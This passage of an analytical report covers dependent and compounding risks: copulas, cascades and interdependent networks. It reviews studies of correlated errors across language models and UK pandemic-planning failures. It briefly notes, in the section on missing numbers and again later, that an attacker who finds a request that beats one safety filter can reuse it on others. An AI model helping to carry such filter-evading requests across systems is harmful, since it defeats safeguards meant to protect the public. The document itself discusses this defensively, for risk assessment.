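If the losses are independent, C(0.99, 0.99) is 0.99 × 0.99, and the probability that both losses exceed their 99th percentiles is 0.01%. In the lockstep example, C(0.99, 0.99) is 0.99, and that probability is 1%. Each loss taken alone has the same percentiles in both cases, so only the copula differs.

Tail dependence is the kind of dependence that matters most for catastrophes. The tail-dependence coefficient is the probability that one loss is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as "extreme" comes to mean rarer and rarer events. In symbols, it is the limit of P(V > u | U > u) as u approaches 1, where U and V are the two losses' percentiles. The coefficient is 1, the highest possible value, in the lockstep example, but 0 in a normal copula with any correlation below 1. An analyst who measures a correlation of 0.8 and uses it in a normal copula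 has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the most extreme losses hardly ever coincide.

Tail dependence is hard to measure directly because the evidence lies in the rarest events. *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) surveys several estimation methods and compares them by simulation. Every method estimates a limit from a finite record, and ten years of monthly data contain only one or two months in the worst 1%.

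### Cascades and the threshold at one

Stressed years raise the chance of harms that are otherwise unconnected. In a cascade, each failure can cause more, and the result depends on how many it causes on average. Call this number R. One initial failure causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

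This is the same sum as for the feedback loops in Bales's polycrisis, applied to the number of failures. An assessor who counts only initial failures will underestimate the total by a factor of two if R is 0.5 and by a factor of ten if R is 0.9. Both values of R are invented.

The expected total becomes very sensitive to R as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by about a tenth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. A small measurement error or a small loss of response capacity can therefore change the result greatly in a system already close to the threshold.

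At R = 1 the sum has no finite value. Above 1, some cascades die out by chance, while others keep growing until someone intervenes or nothing is left to fail. If R is 1.1 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, about 82% of cascades stop by themselves. Ten in a row would all do so about 14% of the time. A run of small incidents that all stopped by themselves is therefore weak evidence that R is safely below 1.

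This calculation assumes that failures branch outward, each causing the same average number of further failures. In infrastructure, failures can also return to the system they came from. A power station, for example, needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, the preprint of the 2010 study that Kasirzadeh cites, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how this feedback affects two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other.

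The cascade in their model proceeds in rounds. A random fraction of the nodes in network A fails, and their partners in network B fail with them. This breaks A into pieces, and only nodes in the largest piece keep working. The partners of the nodes outside that piece then fail in B, which breaks up in a different place because its nodes are linked differently. That disables more nodes in A, and the process continues until no more nodes fail.

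The physicists' main result is that two interdependent networks can take less damage than a single network. If the links are random and each node has k of them on average, a single network keeps a large working piece as long as a fraction 1/k of its nodes survives the initial failure, while two interdependent networks need about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it falls apart completely, but the interdependent pair can lose only about 39%.

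The pair also collapses more suddenly. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), the working part of an isolated network shrinks continuously to nothing as damage increases, whereas interdependent networks collapse abruptly. By the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, in a pair with four links per node, an initial loss of 38% leaves about 37% of nodes working once the cascade ends, while an initial loss of 40% leaves none.

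After the 40% loss, the working share falls from 60% to 53%. In a single network the losses would stop there, but in the pair the share keeps falling, to 43%, 39% and 36%. Each round does less damage than the one before until about the eighth, which removes only 1.4 percentage points, and an operator watching the figures could reasonably conclude that the system was stabilizing. Then the losses grow again, and by about the fifteenth round no large working piece remains.

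Buldyrev and colleagues also found that assessing networks separately can favor a design that makes them more fragile as a pair. A network with a few heavily connected hubs and many poorly connected nodes withstands random failures better than a more even network with the same average number of links, because a random failure rarely hits a hub. But in an interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. This makes a pair of uneven networks more vulnerable than a pair of more even ones.

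The evidence for all this is mathematical, and computer simulations agree closely with it. Real systems are in some ways less brittle than the basic model, in which every node depends entirely on its partner and nobody repairs anything. A hospital has a backup generator, for example, and an electricity company has engineers who make repairs. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later account with the same title, also covers networks that depend only partly on each other. The model makes a sudden collapse of linked systems plausible, but no one can apply its 39% threshold to a real power grid, let alone to an economy full of AI agents.

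### When coinciding costs extra

So far, each harm has caused the same loss whether or not another happened. Compounding adds a loss that occurs only when harms coincide, as in the night-time evacuation to shelters that don't exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two harms each have a 10% chance of happening and cause a loss of 10 units, with an extra loss of 30 if both happen. Adding up the separate estimates gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0. The true expected loss is 2.0 plus 30 times the chance that both happen.

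| How the two harms are related | Chance of both | Expected loss if costs simply add | Expected loss with the extra 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| They are independent | 1% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| A fifth of each risk has a shared cause | 2.6% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| They always coincide | 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The third column never changes, because averages add whether or not the harms are connected. In the fourth column, compounding raises the expected loss even when the harms are independent, and dependence raises it further. An assessor who missed both effects would underestimate the expected loss by 0.8 units, 0.3 from compounding alone and 0.5 from the shared cause.

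The average loss understates the danger in this example. The extra loss raises the total in the worst case from 20 to 50, and the shared cause makes that case more than twice as likely. A government that could absorb a loss of 20 but not 50 would care much more about these changes than about the rise in the average from 2.0 to 2.8.

### When dependence lowers the risk

The first row of the table shows negative dependence, as with the power cut that stops an AI-run attack, and the extra loss never occurs.

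Learning can help more than this, because it also makes the later harm less likely. Suppose a small AI accident has a 10% chance and would cause a loss of 10, and a later, larger one has a 10% chance and would cause a loss of 100. Adding their expected losses gives 11. If the small accident leads to rules that cut the chance of the large one to 2%, the total expected loss is 1 + 100 × (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%), or 10.2. These numbers are invented and assume very effective rules, but the reduction is still modest because the small accident usually doesn't happen.

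Positive dependence can also reduce risk. In the ten-harm example, 40% of years contain at least one harm if the harms are independent, but only 26% do if they cluster in stressed years. Clustering therefore makes survival more likely if any one of the ten harms would end civilisation, but much less likely if it takes five at once. Similarly, if any of 20 shocks could topple a fragile society and each has a 3% chance of occurring in a given year, the yearly chance of collapse is 46% if the shocks are independent but 3% if they always occur in the same years. Someone who worries about a single decisive event and someone who worries about accumulation could therefore agree that AI risks are positively dependent but disagree about whether this makes catastrophe more likely.

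The choice of risk measure can also determine whether dependence appears to raise or lower the total risk. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification* examines value-at-risk, the measure in the EU's Solvency II rules for insurers, which is roughly the loss that an insurer will exceed in no more than one year in 200. On this measure, risks with positive tail dependence do not always offer less benefit from diversification. In an invented example, two risks each have a 0.3% chance of causing a loss of 100 in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.6%, which is more than one in 200, so the value-at-risk is 100. If they always strike together, the chance of any loss is only 0.3%, so the value-at-risk is zero, even though a loss of 200 is far more likely than if they were independent.

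### The missing numbers for AI

Someone has to estimate the β, R or copula used in these formulas, and the nuclear industry shows how much work that takes. Using a database of common-cause failures that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Ma and colleagues find that dependence varies greatly with the cause. When environmental conditions such as heat, smoke or debris cause the failure, the share of double failures can be up to 16 times the general figure. They also doubt that numbers measured within one reactor unit apply between neighbouring units, where the dependence is probably weaker.

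Even this industry is running short of data because its equipment now fails less often. The database contains 164 common-cause failures for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020, two of which were complete failures. Ma and colleagues warn that meaningful estimates may soon require a new method.

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. AI risk assessors have nothing comparable. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that assessors can't simply borrow the engineers' approach, because a modern AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and retraining or a new release can change how it fails.

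Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that treating every phishing attempt as an independent trial underestimates the risk of an eventual breach, because attackers who fail 100 times use what they learned on the next attempt. Similarly, someone who finds a phrasing that beats the first pathogen filter will try it on the second, so a β measured from accidental failures would be too low for an attacker looking for a flaw that both filters share.

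Touzet and colleagues also find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events. Some methods for scoring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, combine the supporting arguments as if they were independent. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that this misuse leads to harm. Each step is conditional on the one before, so the product accounts for dependence within a scenario. It doesn't measure how one scenario changes the chance of another, although Wisakanto and colleagues do ask assessors to consider whether correlation or accumulation might amplify a risk.

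When data are missing, assessors can ask experts for the conditional probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend recording the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events depend on which. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that reliance on shared models may make AI failures correlated, but they decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihoods in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact percentages. Some errors from ignoring dependence are small enough to fit within a band. With two filters, for example, the true figure is 2.6% instead of 1%, which may not change the band. With three filters the error is a factor of 20, and in the stressed-year example it is about 290, which is too large to fit within any reasonable band. Which of these cases is closest to AI depends on how often different systems fail together.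 Researchers have begun to measure this for at least one kind of failure, the mistakes language models make when they answer the same questions.

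## Experiments on whether AI models fail together

A shared algorithm can do harm even if it never malfunctions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is slightly more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of getting an independent opinion from its own evaluator. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, evaluators put the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each firm hires someone worth 62.1 on average if both use evaluators. If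 one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 63.8 and its rival's falls to 61.4, so the rival switches too, and both end up with 61.8. The loss in this invented example is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) focuses on what happens to applicants when many organisations use the same system, or systems that share components such as training data. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems tend to fail the same people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one good applicant in 400 is rejected by all five (0.3⁵). If all five use the same model, 30% are. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 30% error rate in both cases.

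### How often models give the same wrong answer

Employers might hope to avoid this by buying from different AI companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. They used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs.

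Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A HELM question has three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random picks would match 12.7% of the time, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair there matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

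Pairs from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Pairs with the same base architecture matched 7.6 points more often on Hugging Face, the only one of the three datasets that recorded architecture consistently. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than company. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate match on about 74%.

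This seems to be bad news because it suggests that models' errors will become more alike as the models improve, but there are less worrying explanations. Good models get the straightforward questions right, so their remaining errors fall on misleading questions, which tend to draw everyone to the same wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth than others.

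Traps alone do not easily explain the agreement between some pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are directly related. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing, and could not have learned this from the companies' names.

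### When one model marks another's work

AI developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. Kim and colleagues tested how correlated errors affect this practice by grading models against a judge model's answers instead of the official ones. They used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

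In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its judge answers 80 correctly. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the judge marks 5 of those 15 correct, and the model scores 55 + 5 = 60, which equals its true score. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on HELM, the judge marks 9 correct and the score rises to 64.

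The errors that get through are the ones that matter for safety, even though four points may seem small. The judge let through 9 of the model's 40 wrong answers, and a second judge with the same blind spots would not catch them. Similarly, a second pathogen filter built on the same model adds less protection than it seems to.

### Who gets hired when firms share a model

Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest for the same job. If 20 firms picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model, they would all interview the same people and 75% would get none. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than using a single model, but still far more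 than independent choices would. Some of the excluded applicants may not suit the job, so not all of them were necessarily rejected by mistake.

The results changed once each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, applicants who found work were more likely to get a firm they liked when every firm used the same model. The few favourites received many offers, and the firms they turned down had to move down their lists. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

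The firms did worst with one shared model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total value a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The limit covers only the total, however, so the same few people could bear most of the loss.

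### Predicting which models will fail together

A buyer who wants models that fail separately needs some way to recognise them in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried using file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two texts share many patterns, the program can store both in little more space than one. Tieman and Markou gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses per prompt from each model, and calculated the distance between responses x and y as

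(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

where C(x) is the compressed length of x and C(xy) is the compressed length of the two joined together. They then scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and subtracted whatever the scrambled text could account for. What remains reflects how a model arranges its text rather than which characters it uses.

They separately tested the models on ten benchmarks, asking every question five times. Pairs of models that arranged their text more differently shared fewer wrong answers. After allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though six of the ten individual intervals included zero.

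This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, so it would be a weak guide for choosing between two particular models. The difference is clearer between groups of pairs, where shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 among those with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139), which suggests that a buyer can't judge whether models fail independently by noticing that a few of their responses say different things.

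Even the least similar pairs of models shared more errors than expected by chance, in a group that included models as recent as GPT-5.6. But this result depends on how Tieman and Markou define chance. Their baseline accounts for questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but not for questions that are hard for every model, because it uses each model's error rate across the whole benchmark.

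### The same answers with and without a correlation

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that such choices can decide the result. To call models too similar, an analyst needs a null model, an assumption about how often they would agree if they were independent. Raghavan and Nikhil Garg both have a stake in the earlier work, since Raghavan developed the hiring theory with Kleinberg and Garg is one of Kim's co-authors.

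Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions, of which 100 are easy and 100 are hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 16 | 97 |
| Only A right | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Only B right | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 1 | 36 | 24.5 |

Two analysts can correctly calculate different correlations from the same answers. One looks only at the last column, where each model is wrong on 35% of the 200 questions. If the models were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.35 × 0.35 × 200 = 24.5 questions, but they are both wrong on 37, and the correlation between their results is 0.27. The other analyst separates the easy questions from the hard ones and finds that within each group the models share exactly as many errors as independence predicts, so the correlation is zero.

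Jo and colleagues made this change to real data. They reanalysed HELM and Hugging Face results, for 72 and 451 models, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the chance that model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ converts the sum into a probability, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates able models from weak ones. They treated every answer option as an item, so a tempting wrong answer counts as a difficult one. With dᵢ fixed at the same value for all items, the models looked at least as correlated as in earlier studies. Once dᵢ could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

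The models may be less independent than this suggests, because Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions from the models' own answers instead of measuring it separately. A question therefore counts as hard if many of these models get it wrong. Suppose the only evidence that 100 questions in the table are hard is that A, B and their close relatives fail them. If model C, which has a different design and different training data, then gets 90 of them right, the questions no longer look hard, and A and B seem to share a blind spot.

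A second experiment by Jo and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found almost no correlation beyond noise, although models from one company probably have a lot in common. The correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. They then repeated the analysis with simple programs they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty programs of one type, called random forests, seemed unrelated when analysed alone. Adding programs of other types, and then 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random, revealed the forests' similarity. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when an analyst has no models from outside it for comparison.

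Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any correlation. For two AI models, A and B, the null model only needs to sort questions into four kinds, according to whether both, only A, only B, or neither gets them right. Within each kind, a given model's results are all the same, so no correlation remains. They advise justifying the null model in advance, trying several reasonable ones, and investigating if the results differ.

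When Jo and colleagues followed this advice themselves, they could not tell whether the HELM models showed monoculture, perhaps because those models are too alike for shared traits to stand out. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that matched their developer or model family rather than strengths in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists among these models.

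Their objection is strong against anyone who reports a single figure for how alike AI models are, but it does less to reassure someone estimating harm. Whichever analyst is right, A and B are both wrong on 37 of the 200 questions, and an assessor who multiplied their error rates would expect only 24.5. The explanation does affect the remedy, because replacing B with C could prevent most of the joint failures if A and B share a blind spot, but achieves nothing if the questions are hard for every model. An organisation that rarely meets hard cases will see far fewer joint errors than this table suggests.

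### Forecasting errors, and whether people copied them

A poor baseline can also make models look alike when they are not. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the usual formula, averaging three forecasters whose errors are this correlated reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

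However, both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome, so they tend to be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two people who know nothing make unrelated forecasts scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.77. Spiro compares the models' figure with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from an earlier study. Individual Metaculus forecasters answering the same 568 questions would have been a much better comparison.

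Spiro then asked whether the models' errors had influenced human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast just before that month with its forecast from the following February. The community had moved slightly towards the models' estimates, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' estimates also pointed towards the eventual outcomes, so forecasters could have moved the same way by learning more over those three months, without any help from AI. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, the community moved 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between its forecast and theirs. The 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73, so the true effect could well be zero.

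This is weak evidence that people didn't copy the models. By Spiro's calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to have a good chance. The models were also newer than any that forecasters could have consulted in February 2023. And Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to a chatbot, because they are unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

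Spiro also compared which subjects people and models were too confident about. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. In technology, both overestimated the chance of a yes outcome by about 25 percentage points. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects the change could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, people's and models' errors have a common cause, and a person who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may get an answer with the same bias as their own.

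### Training models to fail separately

If shared data make models fail together, developers might try to train each model differently. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked how far this can work with only one dataset. They wanted to produce several models that are each accurate but rarely all misjudge the same person. The work is purely mathematical and covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

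They found that the answer depends on why the models err. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples. If this randomness caused an applicant's rejection, training again on the same data may well lead to a different decision. But if the data include nobody like the applicant, every model trained on them is likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group with unusual records. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 2,000 people the chance is 13.5%, and with 5,000 it is 0.7%. Training 20 models instead of one on the original 1,000 records leaves the chance at 37%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, whatever the training method, reducing the chance of joint failure for a particular person to γ requires multiplying the data by a factor proportional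 to log(1/γ).

Their method for the other kind of error relies, oddly enough, on consistency. They consider training procedures that, if the random choices stay the same, usually give a person the same answer even when the dataset changes. An error then depends mostly on the random choices, and making new ones gives the person a fresh chance. Let q be the chance that one model misjudges the person, which must be below a half, and let ρ be the chance that changing the dataset changes the answer. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the dataset is one for which the chance that all k models fail is at most

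(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models will all fail at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. This is worse than the 0.0125% for three independent models, but better than 5%.

Procedures this consistent need a lot of data, in an amount that grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who only wants models to fail separately would usually do better to split the data and train each model on its own share. It isn't obvious how to apply either approach to today's language models, whose developers may all draw on much of the same public internet. Cohen and colleagues leave models that share pretrained components to future work.

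### From shared errors to simultaneous failures

The 60% agreement on HELM is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that one fails when the other does. For a pair of filters against pathogen requests, it makes no difference how each one goes wrong. The beta-factor model requires an estimate of how often the second filter misses a request that the first has missed. In the table of 200 questions, B is wrong on 37 of the 70 questions that A gets wrong, or 53%, compared with 35% if the two were independent. Matching answers matter more when models vote, because the same wrong answer from three models wins unanimously, whereas three different wrong answers produce no majority, which may alert someone.

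Benchmarks also put the same question to every model, whereas a hospital and a bank rarely ask the same question. Suppose both use the same model, which errs in 5% of cases, and each handles 1,000 cases a day. Each will average about 50 errors a day, and unless something connects their cases, a day with unusually many errors at the hospital is no more likely than any other to have unusually many at the bank. Their errors will rise together only if some event sends both of them cases that the model handles badly.

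How likely AI models are to fail at the same time varies a lot by setting. Real job applicants send the same CV to 20 firms, as in the simulated job market. An attacker who finds a request that defeats one model can quickly try it on every similar model, and trading systems may all react to the same price. In these cases, shared errors on a benchmark are good reason to expect simultaneous failures. They are a much weaker reason when the systems do unrelated work for different people.

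None of these experiments let models act on one another's answers, so they are evidence about common causes, not cascades. The judging test comes closest, since it shows how an error can survive a check by another model, but whether the error then spreads depends on what the next system does with it. Tieman and Markou point out that AI agents also have memory, tools and messages from other agents, any of which could increase or reduce the differences between the underlying models. They tested models only in pairs, without these additions, and leave groups of agents to later work.

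An assessor could therefore use these measurements to judge how many systems a shared flaw might affect, provided the test questions resemble the cases those systems handle. They don't show how often something will trigger the flaw everywhere at once, or whether the people in charge will notice in time. Estimating either would require records of how linked systems have failed in use.

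## Pandemic planning, reactor safety and banking: cases where a narrow assessment missed the larger risk

Official inquiries have examined in detail how planners in older fields missed a large risk, while AI has few such records. British officials prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, American nuclear regulators concentrated on the wrong kind of reactor accident, and bank supervisors checked each bank without asking how the banks might affect one another. Planners who chose the wrong scenario may only have needed a better one, so these cases support assessing risks jointly only where a better single scenario would also have failed.

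### British pandemic planning before Covid-19

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

The national risk assessment, the classified document behind the public register, contained two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for an "emerging infectious disease". Officials modelled the second on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide. In the table, casualties are people harmed but not killed.

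| Year of assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000. That is more than 1,100 times the 2019 figure for an emerging disease, but just over a quarter of the influenza figure. The planners had not underestimated how deadly a pandemic could be. Their influenza scenario has one death per 40 casualties, whereas Hallett puts Covid-19's case fatality ratio at 0.5–1%, or one death per 100 to 200 cases.

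Officials did not consider an outbreak that was as large as the influenza scenario but that the country would try to contain. In the influenza scenario, they assumed no countermeasures, because the effect of any countermeasure would depend on the virus. In the smaller scenario, with 2,000 casualties, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Nobody worked out what it would take to trace the contacts of millions.

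In 2013, the scientists who advised on the smaller scenario called such an outbreak likely but said they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The health department nevertheless made a repeat of SARS its worst case. Successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 also stated that the department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed.

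Officials also assessed emergencies largely one at a time. In July 2019, five months before doctors in Wuhan found the first cluster of Covid-19 cases, Patrick Vallance wrote to warn Katharine Hammond that many risks contribute to or amplify others, and that the method did not capture this well enough. Vallance was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessment. She agreed that it was something to explore.

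The government's only pandemic strategy was written for influenza in 2011, and ministers virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to use it. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home. No one had assessed the side effects of such an order, because the scenarios did not include one. GDP fell by 25% between February and April, a drop that a government board later attributed partly to lockdown. The health service had been running close to capacity, if not beyond it, in normal times, and millions of patients did not seek or did not get treatment for other conditions.

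Hallett identifies five flaws in how the UK assessed risk. To address them, she asks the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, in her third recommendation, to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and to develop a new approach together.

| Flaw before 2020 | What the new approach should do |
|---|---|
| Planners relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood | Assess a wider range of scenarios that represent the different risks and the range within each kind |
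| They planned to cope with the disease instead of preventing its spread | Consider how to prevent and mitigate an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences |
| They took too little account of interconnected risks and of a "domino effect", which the response to a pandemic can also set off | Analyse fully how the combined impacts of different risks may complicate or worsen an emergency |
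| They failed to appreciate long-term risks and the range of people whom a pandemic, or the response to it, could hurt | Assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones, including how they may interact, and assess the impact of each risk on vulnerable people |
| They did not connect the assessment to a plan, and so neglected the skills, technology and infrastructure for testing and tracing | Take the country's capacity and capabilities into account |

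The governments should also produce assessments that fit the circumstances of each nation and of the UK as a whole.

A better single scenario would have dealt with the first two flaws. If officials had planned for a coronavirus pandemic that the government tries to contain, they would have seen the need for mass testing without studying any other risk. A better scenario would have done less about the third flaw. Hallett describes a chain in which a pandemic leads the government to restrict daily life, the restrictions force it to borrow for emergency support, and the debt leaves less money for healthcare during the pandemic and afterwards. The health department was responsible for the disease scenario, but much of this chain involves the Treasury. The fourth flaw also involves an interaction, because heart disease, diabetes and obesity had built up over many years and made people more likely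 to die from the virus.

Hammond told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that her secretariat did not have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that mapping the links between risks is difficult and takes a lot of staff, but she thinks governments must do it anyway. She also makes the task smaller by putting "whole-system" emergencies, which engage every part of the government's response, in a separate category. An official could then map the links for a few of these emergencies first and the rest of the register later.

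Better risk assessment alone would not have been enough. Hallett also blames an extremely complex emergency-planning bureaucracy, ministers who didn't challenge their advisers, and advisers who were prone to groupthink.

### What the British government has changed

The government has since changed its pandemic plans more than its method of assessing risk. Officials added more general pandemic scenarios to the 2022 assessment. The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published on 25 March 2026, replaced the 2011 influenza strategy and sets out improvements for England to complete by 2030. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), planners now allow for all five ways diseases spread, such as through the air or by insect bites.

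In autumn 2025 the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Participants responded to a new virus from a fictional island. It was an enterovirus, one of a group of viruses that can cause meningitis. Ministers acknowledged to Parliament that the scenario was based on a single disease, but argued that the lessons would apply to a range of diseases. The full findings are due in winter 2026.

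The method itself has changed more slowly. The UK Government (2025) agreed in January that planners should not use a single worst case in isolation, but defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for building general capabilities, which responders can use for any type or number of emergencies. This argument is sensible for things that most emergencies require, such as hospital beds or trained crisis managers. It is weaker for a capability like large-scale contact tracing, which the chosen scenario gave no reason to build.

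As of July 2026, the Cabinet Office still published one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. It was reviewing this method, including whether to use several scenarios for each, and planned to introduce changes from 2027, seven years after the pandemic reached Britain.

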